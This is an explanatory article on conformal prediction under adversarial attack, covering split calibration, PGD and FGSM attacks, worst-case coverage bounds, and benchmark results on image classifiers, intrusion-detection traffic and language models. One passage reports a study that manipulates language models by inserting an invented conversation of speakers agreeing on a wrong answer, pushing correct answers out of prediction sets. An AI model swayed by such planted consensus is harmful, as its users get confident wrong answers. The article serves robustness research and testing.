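# Conformal prediction under adversarial inputs: how the model's weakness reaches the prediction set, and how to repair it

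## How conformal prediction works and what an adversarial input is

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a trained model's output into a set of possible answers. The user picks an error rate, say 10%, and the method returns sets that contain the true answer with probability at least 90%. For an image classifier, the set might be {cat} on a clear photograph and {cat, dog} on a blurred one. The guarantee holds for any model and any data distribution, provided that new inputs come from the same source as the labelled examples used to set up the method.

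An adversarial input breaks that last condition. It is an ordinary input that somebody has deliberately altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model gets it wrong.

Conformal prediction and the study of adversarial inputs developed separately. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) traces conformal prediction to two papers of 1998 and 1999 by Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and their co-authors, with roots in much older statistical work on rank tests. Adversarial inputs became a research field only after 2013, when deep networks had begun to recognise images well.

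### The split conformal procedure

In its general form, conformal prediction retrains the model for every label it considers, which is impractical for a large neural network. Split conformal prediction, introduced in 2002, trains the model only once. It is now the most widely used form and works as follows.

1. Train a model on one part of the labelled data.
2. Choose a score s(x, y), a number that measures how badly label y fits input x according to the model. Higher is worse.
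3. Take n labelled points that played no part in training, the calibration points, and compute the score of each one's true label.
4. Sort these n scores and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold. Here α is the chosen error rate, and the brackets mean rounding up.
5. For a new input, compute the score of every possible label. Each label that scores at or below the threshold enters the prediction set.

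Papers on adversarial attacks call this procedure "standard" or "vanilla" conformal prediction when the calibration data are clean and the threshold is not adjusted for tampering.

The simplest score for a classifier is one minus the probability the model assigns to the label. Most classifiers end in a softmax layer, which outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each label. These numbers add up to 1 and are used as the probabilities, whether or not they are accurate. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) open *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* with this score and suggest a calibration set of around 500 points.

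Nineteen points are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a classifier has three labels, cat, dog and fox, and the scores of the true labels on 19 held-out images are, in order:

0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.18, 0.20, 0.24, 0.28, 0.33, 0.38, 0.44, 0.50, 0.57, 0.65, 0.80

With α = 0.1 the rank is (19+1) × 0.9 = 18, and the 18th smallest score is 0.65. A label therefore enters the set exactly when the model gives it a probability of at least 0.35. Three new images might come out like this:

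| Probabilities (cat, dog, fox) | Scores | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.25, 0.05 | 0.30, 0.75, 0.95 | {cat} |
| 0.45, 0.40, 0.15 | 0.55, 0.60, 0.85 | {cat, dog} |
| 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.66, 0.67, 0.67 | empty |

The rule permits the empty set in the last row, though one would expect a large set from a model that cannot tell the labels apart. An empty set counts as a miss. A deployer who wants to avoid empty sets can add the top label, which can only raise coverage.

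The rank formula also sets the minimum number of calibration points needed to exclude any label, which is nine when α = 0.1. With eight points, the rank is nine but there is no ninth score, so the threshold is infinite by convention and every prediction set contains every label.

### Why the true label gets in

Coverage is the probability that the prediction set contains the true label. The coverage guarantee assumes only that the calibration points and the test point are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from a single distribution, the usual assumption in machine learning, are exchangeable. Draws without replacement from a finite pool are also exchangeable but not independent, so exchangeability is a somewhat weaker assumption.

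The true label of a new test image has a score, although we can't compute it without knowing the label. The 19 calibration scores divide the number line into 20 gaps, counting the one below the smallest score and the one above the largest. Under exchangeability, the test score is equally likely to have any rank among the 20 scores, so it falls into each gap with probability 1/20. The prediction set includes the true label exactly when its score is within the threshold of 0.65. Eighteen of the gaps lie below 0.65, so this happens with probability 18/20, or 90%.

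The same count works for any n. If k is the rank from step 4 and no two scores are equal, coverage is k/(n+1), which is at least 1−α and exceeds it by at most 1/(n+1). Ties can only raise coverage. The "+1" counts the test point, which is also ranked.

The argument also shows why the model must not be trained on the calibration points. A model usually fits its training data better than new data, so the calibration scores would be too low, and so would the threshold. The test score would no longer be equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking.

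The proof does not assume that the model is accurate. Suppose a classifier assigns 1/3 to each of the three labels for every image. All 19 calibration scores are then 2/3, so the threshold is also 2/3 and every set contains all three labels. These sets have 100% coverage but are useless. Angelopoulos and Bates give a similar case in which the scores are pure noise, and each set is a random sample of the labels just large enough to reach the target coverage. A better model gives smaller sets at the same coverage.

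Measured coverage of 90% on clean data is no evidence that the underlying model is good. Average set size is a much better indicator. Because the coverage guarantee assumes nothing about the model, it depends entirely on exchangeability. Adversarial changes to the test inputs break exchangeability, as Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025) point out in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*.

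### Coverage is an average

Statisticians call this coverage marginal because it averages over inputs. If half of all photographs are taken in the daytime and half at night, a predictor that covers 98% of the daytime photographs and 82% of the night ones has 90% coverage, so a 90% guarantee holds. Cresswell (2025) points out in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* that this matters for fairness, because some groups of people can get lower coverage than others without violating the guarantee. Coverage of 90% for each particular input would be better, but no method can guarantee that without strong assumptions about the data.

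The score 1 − probability tends to make the imbalance worse, because it applies the same cut-off to easy images, where one label has nearly all the probability, and to hard ones, where the probability is spread over several labels. *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage* (Romano, Sesia and Candès, 2020) introduced a different score to reduce this problem, and the resulting method is called adaptive prediction sets (APS). As defined in *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025), the APS score of a label is the total probability of all labels that the model ranks above it, plus a random fraction of the label's own probability. For the first image in the table, cat scores between 0 and 0.70, dog between 0.70 and 0.95, and fox between 0.95 and 1. The threshold comes from calibration as before, but its value will differ because the scores do.

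APS makes coverage more even across images, but not equal. *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction* (2020) reports a test with a 90% target in which APS sets of 101 to 1,000 labels contained the true label 97% of the time. Overall coverage stayed at the target, so coverage on the easier images must have been below 90%.

The 90% is also an average over all the calibration sets that one might have drawn, whereas a deployer has just one and keeps using it. For independent data without ties, Angelopoulos and colleagues derive that the long-run coverage from one calibration set exactly follows a Beta distribution, a standard distribution on the interval from 0 to 1. In the example, its parameters are 18 and 2, so the mean is 0.90, the standard deviation is about 0.065, and roughly one calibration set in twelve would leave true coverage below 80%. With 1,000 calibration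 points, the standard deviation shrinks to about one percentage point. A modest shortfall in coverage with a small calibration set can therefore be due to chance.

### Adversarial inputs

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that they could make an image classifier fail by making a change to the image that people could hardly perceive. They obtained the change by searching for one that maximised the network's prediction error. The same change could also fool a second network trained on a different part of the data, so an attacker does not always need access to the model under attack.

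Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that such a small change matters mainly because networks behave too much like linear functions. A linear function is a weighted sum of its inputs. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. If an attacker shifts each number in the harmful direction by an amount ε too small to see, the 3,072 small effects add up to a change in the output of ε times the sum of the absolute weights.

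Any precise statement about attacks needs a limit on what the attacker may do. Researchers usually set it as a ball around the original input, containing every input within a given distance of it. The radius of the ball is the perturbation budget, and the distance is most often one of these two:

- The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single number in the input. A ball of radius ε lets the attacker change every pixel value, but none by more than ε.
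- The ℓ2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of squared changes. The attacker can spread the budget thinly or spend it in a few places.

A radius means little without its norm, the measure of length it uses. If the image's 3,072 numbers are scaled to run from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 permits a shift of eight brightness levels in every number at once, which has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 rules out that shift but allows a single number to change by half the full brightness range, which the ℓ∞ budget forbids. Both balls only roughly capture which images look the same to a person. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses the ℓ∞ ball but acknowledges that the field needs fuller notions of visual similarity.

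The attacker searches the ball for the input where the model's loss is highest. The loss measures the model's error on the correct label. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights and adjusts them to reduce the loss. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the input to change the input so that the loss rises. For the cat image above, this lowers the probability of "cat" from 0.70.

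Goodfellow and colleagues proposed doing this in one step, known as the fast gradient sign method: add ε to every number whose increase would raise the loss, and subtract ε from the rest. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps instead. Each has the form

x_new = Π( x + η · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)) )

where L(x, y) is the loss on the correct label y, ∇ₓL is its gradient with respect to the input, and η is the step size. Π stands for projection: if the step has left the ball, Π moves the point back to the nearest place inside it. For an ℓ∞ ball that only means clipping each number to within ε of its original value. The attacker starts from a random point in the ball, repeats the step until the loss stops rising, and may begin again from other random points and keep the most damaging result. (The name says "descent" although the loss goes up, because the procedure descends on the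 negative of the loss.) For an ℓ2 ball the attacker usually steps along the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, instead of its sign.

To test how much the starting point matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of five images. The runs ended at many different points but with nearly the same loss, and the researchers conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. They acknowledged that isolated points with a much higher loss might still exist. A successful PGD run proves that the model fails at a particular point in the ball, but when a run fails, a stronger search might still find such a point.

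Models remain vulnerable to adversarial inputs after more than a decade of work on the problem. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defences. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) concerns the continuing vulnerability of convolutional networks, a common design for image recognition. It gives the example of a panda image that the network classifies correctly until a change invisible to the human eye leads to a different answer.

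## How an attack on the model reaches the prediction set

Calibration fixes the threshold for every later image. In the running example the threshold is 0.65, so a label enters the set exactly when the model gives it a probability of at least 0.35. The conformal step uses only the model's three probabilities, so an attacker who can change them can change the set. An altered photograph of a cat gets the same set as an unaltered photograph of a dog if the model outputs the same three probabilities for both.

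An attacker can attack the prediction set without knowing its threshold or even that it exists. Developers usually train classifiers on the cross-entropy loss, which equals −log p when the true label has probability p. The true label's score is 1 − p. Both rise as p falls, so the input with the highest loss inside the perturbation budget also has the highest score for the true label. Using PGD to raise the model's loss therefore also raises this score, which can push the true label out of the prediction set. The APS score tracks the loss less closely because it depends on which labels the model ranks above the true one.

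### Misclassification and loss of coverage

Here is the cat image from the running example, followed by four alterations of it. The true label is cat throughout.

| Probabilities (cat, dog, fox) | Score of cat | Model's top label | Prediction set | Cat covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.25, 0.05 (unaltered) | 0.30 | cat | {cat} | yes |
| 0.30, 0.65, 0.05 | 0.70 | dog | {dog} | no |
| 0.40, 0.55, 0.05 | 0.60 | dog | {cat, dog} | yes |
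| 0.55, 0.40, 0.05 | 0.45 | cat | {cat, dog} | yes |
| 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.66 | cat | empty | no |

The set {dog} is the worst outcome for the user. It is wrong, but it is as small as the correct set {cat} was, so the user can't detect the error from its size. Cresswell makes the general point that, under attack, prediction sets can make a prediction look far more certain than it is.

When cat falls only to 0.40, the model misclassifies the image but the set still contains the true label. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024), in *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets*, distinguish attacks on a classifier, which try to change the predicted class, from attacks on a conformal predictor, which try to push the true label out of the set. Pushing the true label out takes a stronger attack in the example. With fox held at 0.05, dog overtakes cat once cat drops below 0.475, but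 cat leaves the set only below 0.35.

An attack can also empty the prediction set without changing the top label. If the probabilities are split almost evenly, cat can still be the top label even though no label reaches the 0.35 needed to enter the set. This happens more easily with an accurate model, because its low calibration scores produce a low threshold. With a threshold of 0.30, a label needs a probability of at least 0.70, so an attack that lowers cat from 0.90 to 0.60 leaves the classification correct but the set empty. If the deployer always adds the top label to the set, every miss is also a misclassification, so coverage under attack cannot be lower than accuracy under attack.

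An attacker may also want to make the set larger without removing the true label. With cat at 0.55 and dog at 0.40, the model is still right and the set still contains the true label, but it now includes both cat and dog. Measuring coverage would not detect this attack. Cresswell lists it as a separate way of harming a conformal predictor, and *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) introduces an attack designed to enlarge the set. In *Game-Theoretic Defenses for Robust Conformal Prediction Against Adversarial Attacks in Medical Imaging* (2024), the attacker aims only to maximise set size, while the defender picks a model that keeps the sets small and maintains coverage.

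For the score 1 − p, the threshold limits how large an attacker can make the set. At a threshold of 0.65, each label in the set needs a probability of at least 0.35, and the probabilities add up to 1, so the set can hold at most two labels. At a threshold of 0.80, each label needs only 0.20, so the set can hold up to five if the classifier has that many. Raising the threshold is a common way to restore coverage under attack, but it also allows an attacker to make the set larger.

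### The step of the proof that fails

An attack breaks the coverage proof's claim that the true label's score is equally likely to fall into any of the 20 gaps around the calibration scores, though it doesn't change the rule for entering the set. The claim fails because the calibration scores come from unaltered images, whereas an attacker chose the test image to give the true label a high score. On the unaltered image, the cat score of 0.30 lies in the 13th gap, between 0.28 and 0.33. The attack that lowers the model's probability for cat to 0.30 raises the cat score to 0.70, in the 19th gap, just past the threshold.

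The proof does not limit how often this happens. If the attacker can push the true label's score above 0.65 on every image, coverage is zero, even though the calibration was done correctly. In experiments from *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction* (Gendler, Weng and colleagues, 2022), coverage fell from the intended 90% to about 30%.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes the attacked test point as a possible perturbation of a clean point. The clean point is exchangeable with the calibration data, but the attacked point need not be. The rank argument therefore still applies to the clean image, whose score is at most 0.65 with probability 90%. The deployer never sees the clean image, but if they know how far apart the clean and altered scores can be, they can turn a bound on the clean score into a bound on the altered one. Every bound in the rest of this section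 uses this idea.

### Worst-case coverage

Write B(X) for the set of all inputs within the perturbation budget of a clean input X, and t for the threshold. The lowest coverage that an attacker can cause is

P( sup over x′ in B(X) of s(x′, Y) ≤ t )

where "sup" means the highest value that the score can reach or approach in the ball. In words, a clean input counts as covered only if its true label stays in the set under every permitted alteration. The probability is over clean inputs X and their true labels Y.

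This worst-case coverage assumes an attacker who knows the true label and always finds the worst point in the ball. Real attackers may be weaker, so coverage under their attacks is at least this high. A test with PGD can therefore give only an upper bound on worst-case coverage.

The formula does not contain the model's accuracy. It depends on the clean scores, the threshold, and how far the model lets a score rise. Li (2026), in *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance*, separates these quantities. Let S be the clean score of the true label, and let G be the largest rise that the attacker can cause for that particular input. Then the coverage lost to a worst-case attacker is exactly

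P( t − G < S ≤ t )

An attack can remove coverage only from inputs whose clean scores lie between t − G and the threshold t. Inputs with clean scores above t were already uncovered, and those with scores below t − G stay covered because the attacker can't raise their scores above t.

The loss is thus small if scores can barely change, or if few inputs have scores near the threshold. Li also shows that if no score can rise by more than Ḡ, and the probability density of clean scores near the threshold is at most L, the loss is at most L × Ḡ.

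### A lower limit on standard coverage

Suppose a deployer keeps the standard threshold but knows that no alteration within the budget can raise any score by more than M. Gendler and colleagues use this fact to derive a lower bound on coverage in three steps.

1. The altered score of the true label is at most its clean score plus M.
2. The true label is therefore certain to enter the set if its clean score is at most t − M.
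3. The clean score is exchangeable with the calibration scores, so its rank among them gives the probability. If j of the n calibration scores are at or below t − M, the lower limit is j/(n+1).

With the 19 calibration scores of the running example and t = 0.65, the results are as follows.

| M | t − M | Calibration scores at or below t − M | Lower limit on coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | 18 | 90% |
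| 0.10 | 0.55 | 16 | 80% |
| 0.20 | 0.45 | 15 | 75% |
| 0.40 | 0.25 | 11 | 55% |
| 0.64 | 0.01 | 0 | 0% |

The attacker raised the cat image's score by 0.40, from 0.30 to 0.70. If the attacker could do the same to every image, the calculated coverage would be 55%. Increasing M from 0.10 to 0.20 lowers coverage by only 5 points, because a single calibration score, 0.50, lies between 0.45 and 0.55.

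The calculation is pessimistic in that it applies the largest possible rise to every image. Li's formula gives the exact loss by using a separate G for each input, but G is much harder to know than a single M. Gendler and colleagues point out that even M is generally unknown for an ordinary deep network. Without further analysis of the network, we know only that the score 1 − p never exceeds 1, which gives a lower limit of zero.

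Gendler and colleagues present the result as a theorem that holds for any calibration set. Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, found a mistake in it. The rank argument gives the probability that a new score falls below the j-th smallest calibration score when j is chosen in advance. Here the deployer finds j by looking at the calibration scores, so both j and the resulting lower limit on coverage vary between calibration sets. The true coverage, averaged over calibration sets, is a fixed number, so the lower limit will sometimes be above it.

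An artificial case illustrates the size of the error. Suppose clean scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the attacker raises each by 0.40, up to a maximum of 1. With 19 calibration points and a 90% target, true coverage under this attack is 50%. The calculation gives 47% on average, which is a safe underestimate, but it gives more than 50% for about three in ten calibration sets. The 55% and 80% in the running example are therefore estimates, not guarantees. According to Massena and colleagues, Zargarbashi and colleagues repeat the error in their lower limit for standard coverage. The error does not affect Gendler and colleagues' best-known theorem, which restores coverage by raising the threshold.

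Massena and colleagues also give a sound replacement, which requires a second held-out sample not used in calibration. For each point in this sample, the deployer computes the highest score the true label can reach within the attack budget, or an upper bound on it, and checks whether it is within the threshold. The share of points that pass estimates worst-case coverage, and a binomial correction allows for sampling error. For example, if 800 out of 1,000 points pass, the deployer can be 95% confident that coverage under attack is at least about 74%.

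This result applies to the particular threshold in use, not to an average over thresholds that other calibration sets would have produced. It also holds for all perturbation budgets at once, so the deployer can plot guaranteed coverage against attack strength without a further statistical correction for each point. It requires a way to compute the highest score in a perturbation ball.

### Does the weakness come from the model or from the wrapper?

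Zargarbashi and colleagues write that conformal prediction is vulnerable to adversarial inputs "same as the model itself", which suggests that it inherits the model's weakness. Cresswell names two sources of vulnerability. The first is a model that is not robust, because when an attack changes its outputs a lot, the prediction sets change a lot too. The second is conformal prediction itself, which adds the assumption of exchangeability, and an attacker can easily violate it. A deployer needs a better model to fix the first, but might repair the second by calibrating differently and leaving the model alone.

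The formula for lost coverage supports the view that the weakness is inherited. If G is zero for every input, no coverage is lost, however powerful the attacker. Li proves this for scores that use only input features the attacker cannot influence. The application is network intrusion detection, where a model classifies traffic records as harmless or as some type of attack. Intruders control the number and size of the packets they send, but not everything about how the remote machine responds. If the score ignores whatever the intruder controls, the altered record gets the same prediction set as the original, even if the intruder knows the threshold and the true label.

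The altered records in this case are not exchangeable with the calibration records, but coverage still holds because their scores have not changed. Breaking the exchangeability of the inputs therefore does not reduce coverage by itself, and an attack succeeds only if it changes the model's scores.

Li tested such a restricted set of features on a benchmark of traffic from internet-connected devices. None of 180 attack attempts changed the restricted features, but the restriction lowered the models' accuracy on clean data by 7 to 14 percentage points. Dropping only the features that the intruder sets directly left a coverage gap of 0.5 to 1 percentage point, because some of the remaining features depend on the dropped ones, such as a packet rate computed from a packet count.

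The extreme case is the classifier that gives every label 1/3 on every image. No attack can change its scores, so its sets keep their 100% coverage under any perturbation budget, but they are useless because they always contain all three labels.

There is also a good case for blaming the wrapper, because the same model under the same attack can keep or lose coverage depending on the threshold. If the deployer in the running example had chosen an error rate of 5% instead of 10%, the threshold would be the 19th calibration score, 0.80. The alteration that lowers cat to 0.30 would then give {cat, dog}, which contains the true label even though the model still misclassifies the image. However, the unaltered image would also get {cat, dog} instead of {cat}.

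Another of Li's experiments shows the same on real data. Li trained a language model with eight billion parameters to choose among five traffic labels and set a coverage target of 95%. Randomly changing the features an intruder controls, without searching for the most harmful changes, reduced coverage on the CIC-IDS-2018 benchmark to 39%. Li then recalibrated the threshold on traffic altered in the same random way, which restored coverage to 95% without changing the model.

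But the sets now contained an average of 4.2 of the five labels. On the altered traffic, the model ranked the true label first only 32% of the time and among its top two 59% of the time, so a threshold loose enough to include the true label in 95% of cases also included nearly all the other labels. On another benchmark, HIKARI-2021, the same kind of change reduced coverage only to 85%, and the true label always stayed among the top two. Recalibration restored coverage to about 95% with sets of close to one label. Li concludes that a new threshold can bring the true label back into the set but cannot correct the model's ranking.

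A better model might not have repaired the ranking on CIC-IDS-2018 either. A completely different type of classifier, built from decision trees, showed the same contrast between the benchmarks. Li takes this as evidence that the cause lies in the data. Once an intruder has altered these features, they may no longer carry much information about the true label. Such a limit is less likely for images with changes too small to see, since people can still recognise the animal.

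The conformal wrapper also creates some risks that the bare model does not have. An attack can make the wrapper's stated coverage of 90% false, whereas the bare classifier comes with no guarantee of how often it is right. An attack that only enlarges the set would affect users who rely on the set, but not those who look only at the top label.

Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, derive a bound in which both explanations appear. For a threshold set on clean data and a small attack of strength ε, the gap between actual and intended coverage is at most about

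2 × ε × ‖∇f‖ × g

plus terms for sampling error. Here ‖∇f‖ is the length of the gradient of the true label's probability with respect to the input, which measures how sensitive the model is. The factor g is the density of that probability at the calibrated cut-off. A small attack raises the score by about ε × ‖∇f‖, so apart from the factor of two this agrees with Li's limit of L × Ḡ. Qian and Xing then let the deployer attack the calibration points as well, and the shortfall in coverage shrinks as that calibration attack gets stronger. The deployer can therefore reduce the loss either by training a less sensitive model or by calibrating on attacked inputs.

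The prediction set inherits the model's weakness because an attack changes the set only by changing the model's scores. Repairs can still be made outside the model. If the set only has to contain the true label, a different threshold can be enough, provided that the deployer can reproduce the attack or limit its effect on the scores. If the sets must also be small, the model has to keep the true label near the top of its ranking under attack, and changing the threshold does not change that ranking.

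Cresswell cites *The Pitfalls and Promise of Conformal Inference Under Adversarial Attacks* (2024) for the finding that adversarial training, which is used to make models more robust, also makes them less certain overall, so their prediction sets are larger even on unaltered inputs.

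## Testing a conformal predictor under attack

Worst-case coverage depends on the highest score anywhere in the perturbation ball. Nobody can compute that score exactly for most large networks, so testers usually settle for the highest score an attack algorithm can find. A complete test goes as follows.

1. Choose the error rate α, the score and the perturbation budget (a norm and a radius) before seeing any results.
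2. Take labelled data that played no part in training and split it at random into calibration points and test points.
3. Calibrate the threshold on the unaltered calibration points.
4. Attack each test point within the budget, aiming to raise the score of its true label.
5. Apply the same threshold to the unaltered and the attacked test points, and record coverage and set size for both.
6. Repeat with new random splits, and report the average and the spread.

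The attack is the slow part of the test, but the tester can run it once per input and reuse the result in every split, because the point with the highest score doesn't depend on the threshold.

Coverage on the unaltered points is mainly a check on the code. A random split makes the calibration and test points exchangeable, so average coverage over many splits should be k/(n+1) for any model. If it isn't, there is a mistake, such as calibration points that were also in the training data.

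Coverage measured on a single split varies by chance. With a 90% target and 5,000 points in each half, clean coverage has a standard deviation of about 0.6 percentage points. With a 95% target and 300 points in each half, the standard deviation is about 1.8 points. Repeating the split averages this variation out, but every split reuses the same data and the same trained model, so the spread across splits does not show how much the result would change with new data or after retraining.

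### The first measurements on images

Gendler and colleagues ran this test on three standard image datasets. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small images in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Their models were ResNets, a common type of convolutional network. They set a coverage target of 90% and split the held-out images into calibration and test halves 50 times. The ℓ2 budget was 0.125 for the CIFAR datasets and 0.25 for ImageNet. A budget of 0.125 spread evenly over a CIFAR image changes each color value by only about 0.6 on a scale of 0 to 255.

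They attacked standard conformal prediction with PGD. With the score 1 − p, coverage fell to between 27% and 38%.

Next, they applied the same conformal procedure to ResNets trained on images with random noise added, and averaged the score over many noisy copies of each input, a technique called randomized smoothing. They still set the threshold on clean data, with no allowance for attacks. They attacked this predictor with SmoothAdv, a version of PGD adapted to averaged outputs, and coverage stayed between 86% and 89%.

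| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model: accuracy, clean | 89.94% | 71.03% | 75.69% |
| Standard model: accuracy, attacked | 26.70% | 12.19% | 19.59% |
| Standard model: coverage, attacked | 27.27% | 29.24% | 38.02% |
| Noise-trained model: accuracy, clean | 75.19% | 50.73% | 61.04% |
| Noise-trained model: accuracy, attacked | 65.18% | 40.82% | 53.09% |
| Noise-trained model, smoothed score: coverage, attacked | 86.78% | 87.10% | 88.12% |

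On CIFAR-10, the standard model's coverage under attack is almost the same as its accuracy under attack. Its clean accuracy was about 90%, so its sets needed to hold little more than the top label. On the other two datasets, the sets had to be larger to reach 90% coverage, so they sometimes included the true label even when the model misclassified the attacked image.

The often-quoted fall in coverage to about 30% comes from another network, VGG-19, on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy under PGD was 55%, far above its coverage. With the score 1 − p, a set leaves out the top label only when it is empty, so at least about a quarter of the attacked images must have received an empty set. Adding the top label to every set would have raised coverage to at least 55%.

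The comparison between the two ResNet predictors suggests that the weakness lies mainly in the model. Both used the same rule to set the threshold, and the attack broke exchangeability in the same way for both, but their coverage differed by 50 to 60 percentage points.

The comparison does not show which change made the difference, because the training, the score and the attack algorithm all changed at once. SmoothAdv was the appropriate attack for the smoothed score, but it may have fallen further short of the worst case than PGD did on the standard model. Gendler and colleagues suggest that a better attack might lower the smoothed predictor's coverage further. A cleaner experiment would test both models with both scores, using the strongest available attack on each of the four combinations.

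One of their additional experiments partly separates the effect of training with noise from the effect of smoothing. They smoothed the score of a CIFAR-10 model trained without noise and raised the threshold enough to guarantee coverage. The sets then contained nine of the ten labels on average, so smoothing alone was not enough to give useful sets. Training with noise, however, lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 15 points.

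### Measurements on network traffic and language models

Li's intrusion-detection study of September 2026 used three benchmarks of network traffic, with a coverage target of 95% and 300 calibration and 300 test records in each of three repetitions. The attack changed each feature that an intruder controls by a random amount of up to ε (0.15 or 0.30 in normalised units). Software then adjusted the rest of the record to keep it consistent. These adjustments can exceed ε, and Li does not claim that real network traffic could produce every altered record.

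The results for a language model with eight billion parameters were as follows.

| Benchmark | Standard coverage, ε = 0.15 | Standard coverage, ε = 0.30 | True label among top two, ε = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIKARI-2021 | 85% | 84% | 100% |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 39% | 36% | 59% |
| RT-IoT2022 | 9% | 8% | 52% |

The results varied greatly between benchmarks but changed little when ε was doubled. Coverage fell on RT-IoT2022 for the same two reasons as on CIC-IDS-2018: the threshold calibrated on clean data was too low for the altered traffic, and the attack pushed the true label down the model's ranking. The true label ranked last of five in 8% of RT-IoT2022 cases, so recalibration could reach 95% coverage only if some sets contained every label.

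These changes were random. Li also ran a search on RT-IoT2022 that generated altered records over 20 rounds and kept the one with the worst model score for the true label. With ε still at 0.15, coverage fell below 1% for all three language models tested, although their accuracy on clean traffic was above 99%. The earlier 9% was already very low, but on a benchmark like HIKARI-2021, a tester who tried only random changes could easily mistake 85% coverage for the worst case.

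*Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (Hu and Su, 2026) tested language models on four-option multiple-choice questions. Hu and Su calibrated the threshold while each model answered alone, then showed it the same question with an invented conversation in which other speakers all gave the same wrong answer. Across four open-weight models with seven to nine billion parameters, coverage fell from 90% to 74%. Coverage for a model with 32 billion parameters was 63%, lower than for all but one of the smaller models.

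This attack has no radius, and Hu and Su count only the question as the input, so by their definition the input never changes. Coverage still fails the same way as it does for an altered image, because the true answer's score rises above a threshold the deployer calibrated without the attack.

The shortfall in coverage also depended on the target. It was 16 points at a 90% target and 9 points at 95%. There was no shortfall at 99%, because the threshold was so loose that the sets excluded almost nothing. Comparing two predictors under attack therefore means little unless both have the same target coverage.

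### How a test can make a predictor look better than it is

**The attack is too weak.** Coverage measured under any one attack is only an upper limit on worst-case coverage. In one of Hu and Su's runs, the false conversation pushed the correct answer out of the prediction set for 19.8% of questions but brought it into the set for another 3.2%. An attacker who used the same attack but left those 3.2% unchanged would lower coverage from about 73.5% to about 70%. A tester can make the same correction by trying several attacks, including no change at all, and counting a point as covered only if its true label stays in the set under every one.

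Single-step attacks are a common reason that tests overestimate coverage. The fast gradient sign method follows the gradient at the original input, but the gradient can point in a different direction elsewhere in the ball. Qian and Xing used only this attack to test a ResNet and a vision transformer, with ℓ∞ budgets around 8/255 and 16/255. They chose it because it needs little enough compute to run for many budgets, and because using the same attack in training and testing makes it easier to isolate the effect of calibration. That is reasonable for studying how calibration changes coverage, but it makes the coverage figures less reliable, because a model trained against one kind of step can learn to resist that step and still fail at other points in the ball.

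Qian and Xing also left out ℓ2 attacks, saying that ordinary models keep high accuracy under them. Gendler and colleagues found the opposite with PGD, which cut CIFAR-10 accuracy from 90% to 27% within an ℓ2 radius of 0.125. A difference in radius or attack strength could explain the disagreement. When an attack barely harms an undefended model, the tester should first suspect that the attack is too weak.

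**The attack has the wrong target.** Many attacks are designed to change the model's top label, and some stop once they do. In the running example, such an attack could stop when dog overtakes cat, while cat is still probable enough to stay in the set. The attack would succeed on every such image without reducing coverage.

Attacking the model's top label can bring the true label into the prediction set. If the model already mistakes a cat for a dog, for example, lowering the probability of dog may raise that of cat enough to include it. The tester should therefore maximise the true label's nonconformity score directly. Doing so matters more for APS, whose score does not always rise with the model's loss.

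Li's results on CIC-IDS-2018 show that an attack's success rate can be a poor guide to its effect on coverage. One attack chose the alteration that most reduced a separate model's confidence in its original prediction. It changed 66–72% of the language models' correct answers, but coverage with the recalibrated threshold stayed close to 95%. Another attack queried the language model itself and chose the alteration that was worst for the true label. Its success rate was only somewhat higher, at 78–83%, yet coverage fell to about 87% for one language model and to 76–79% for another. Li attributes the difference to direct access to the model's scores, but the second attack also targeted the true label instead of the original prediction, so the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

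**A test of a robustness guarantee has to stay within the attack budget that the guarantee covers.** Qian and Xing report that in preliminary trials on CIFAR-100, Gendler and colleagues' robust method missed its target coverage under an ℓ∞ attack of 8/255. This does not contradict the method's guarantee, which covers only changes within an ℓ2 ball. An ℓ∞ change of 8/255 can have an ℓ2 length of 1.74, about 14 times the radius that Gendler and colleagues used on CIFAR-100. The trials show that the guarantee does not extend to that attack, but they do not test the guarantee itself.

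**The attack does not account for the predictor's randomness.** Some defences add fresh random noise to the input each time the model runs. The gradient from a single run depends on that run's noise, so a perturbation based on it may have little effect on the next run. An adapted attack averages the gradient over many draws of the noise. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025) found in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* that such an attack was stronger than ordinary PGD against smoothed scores.

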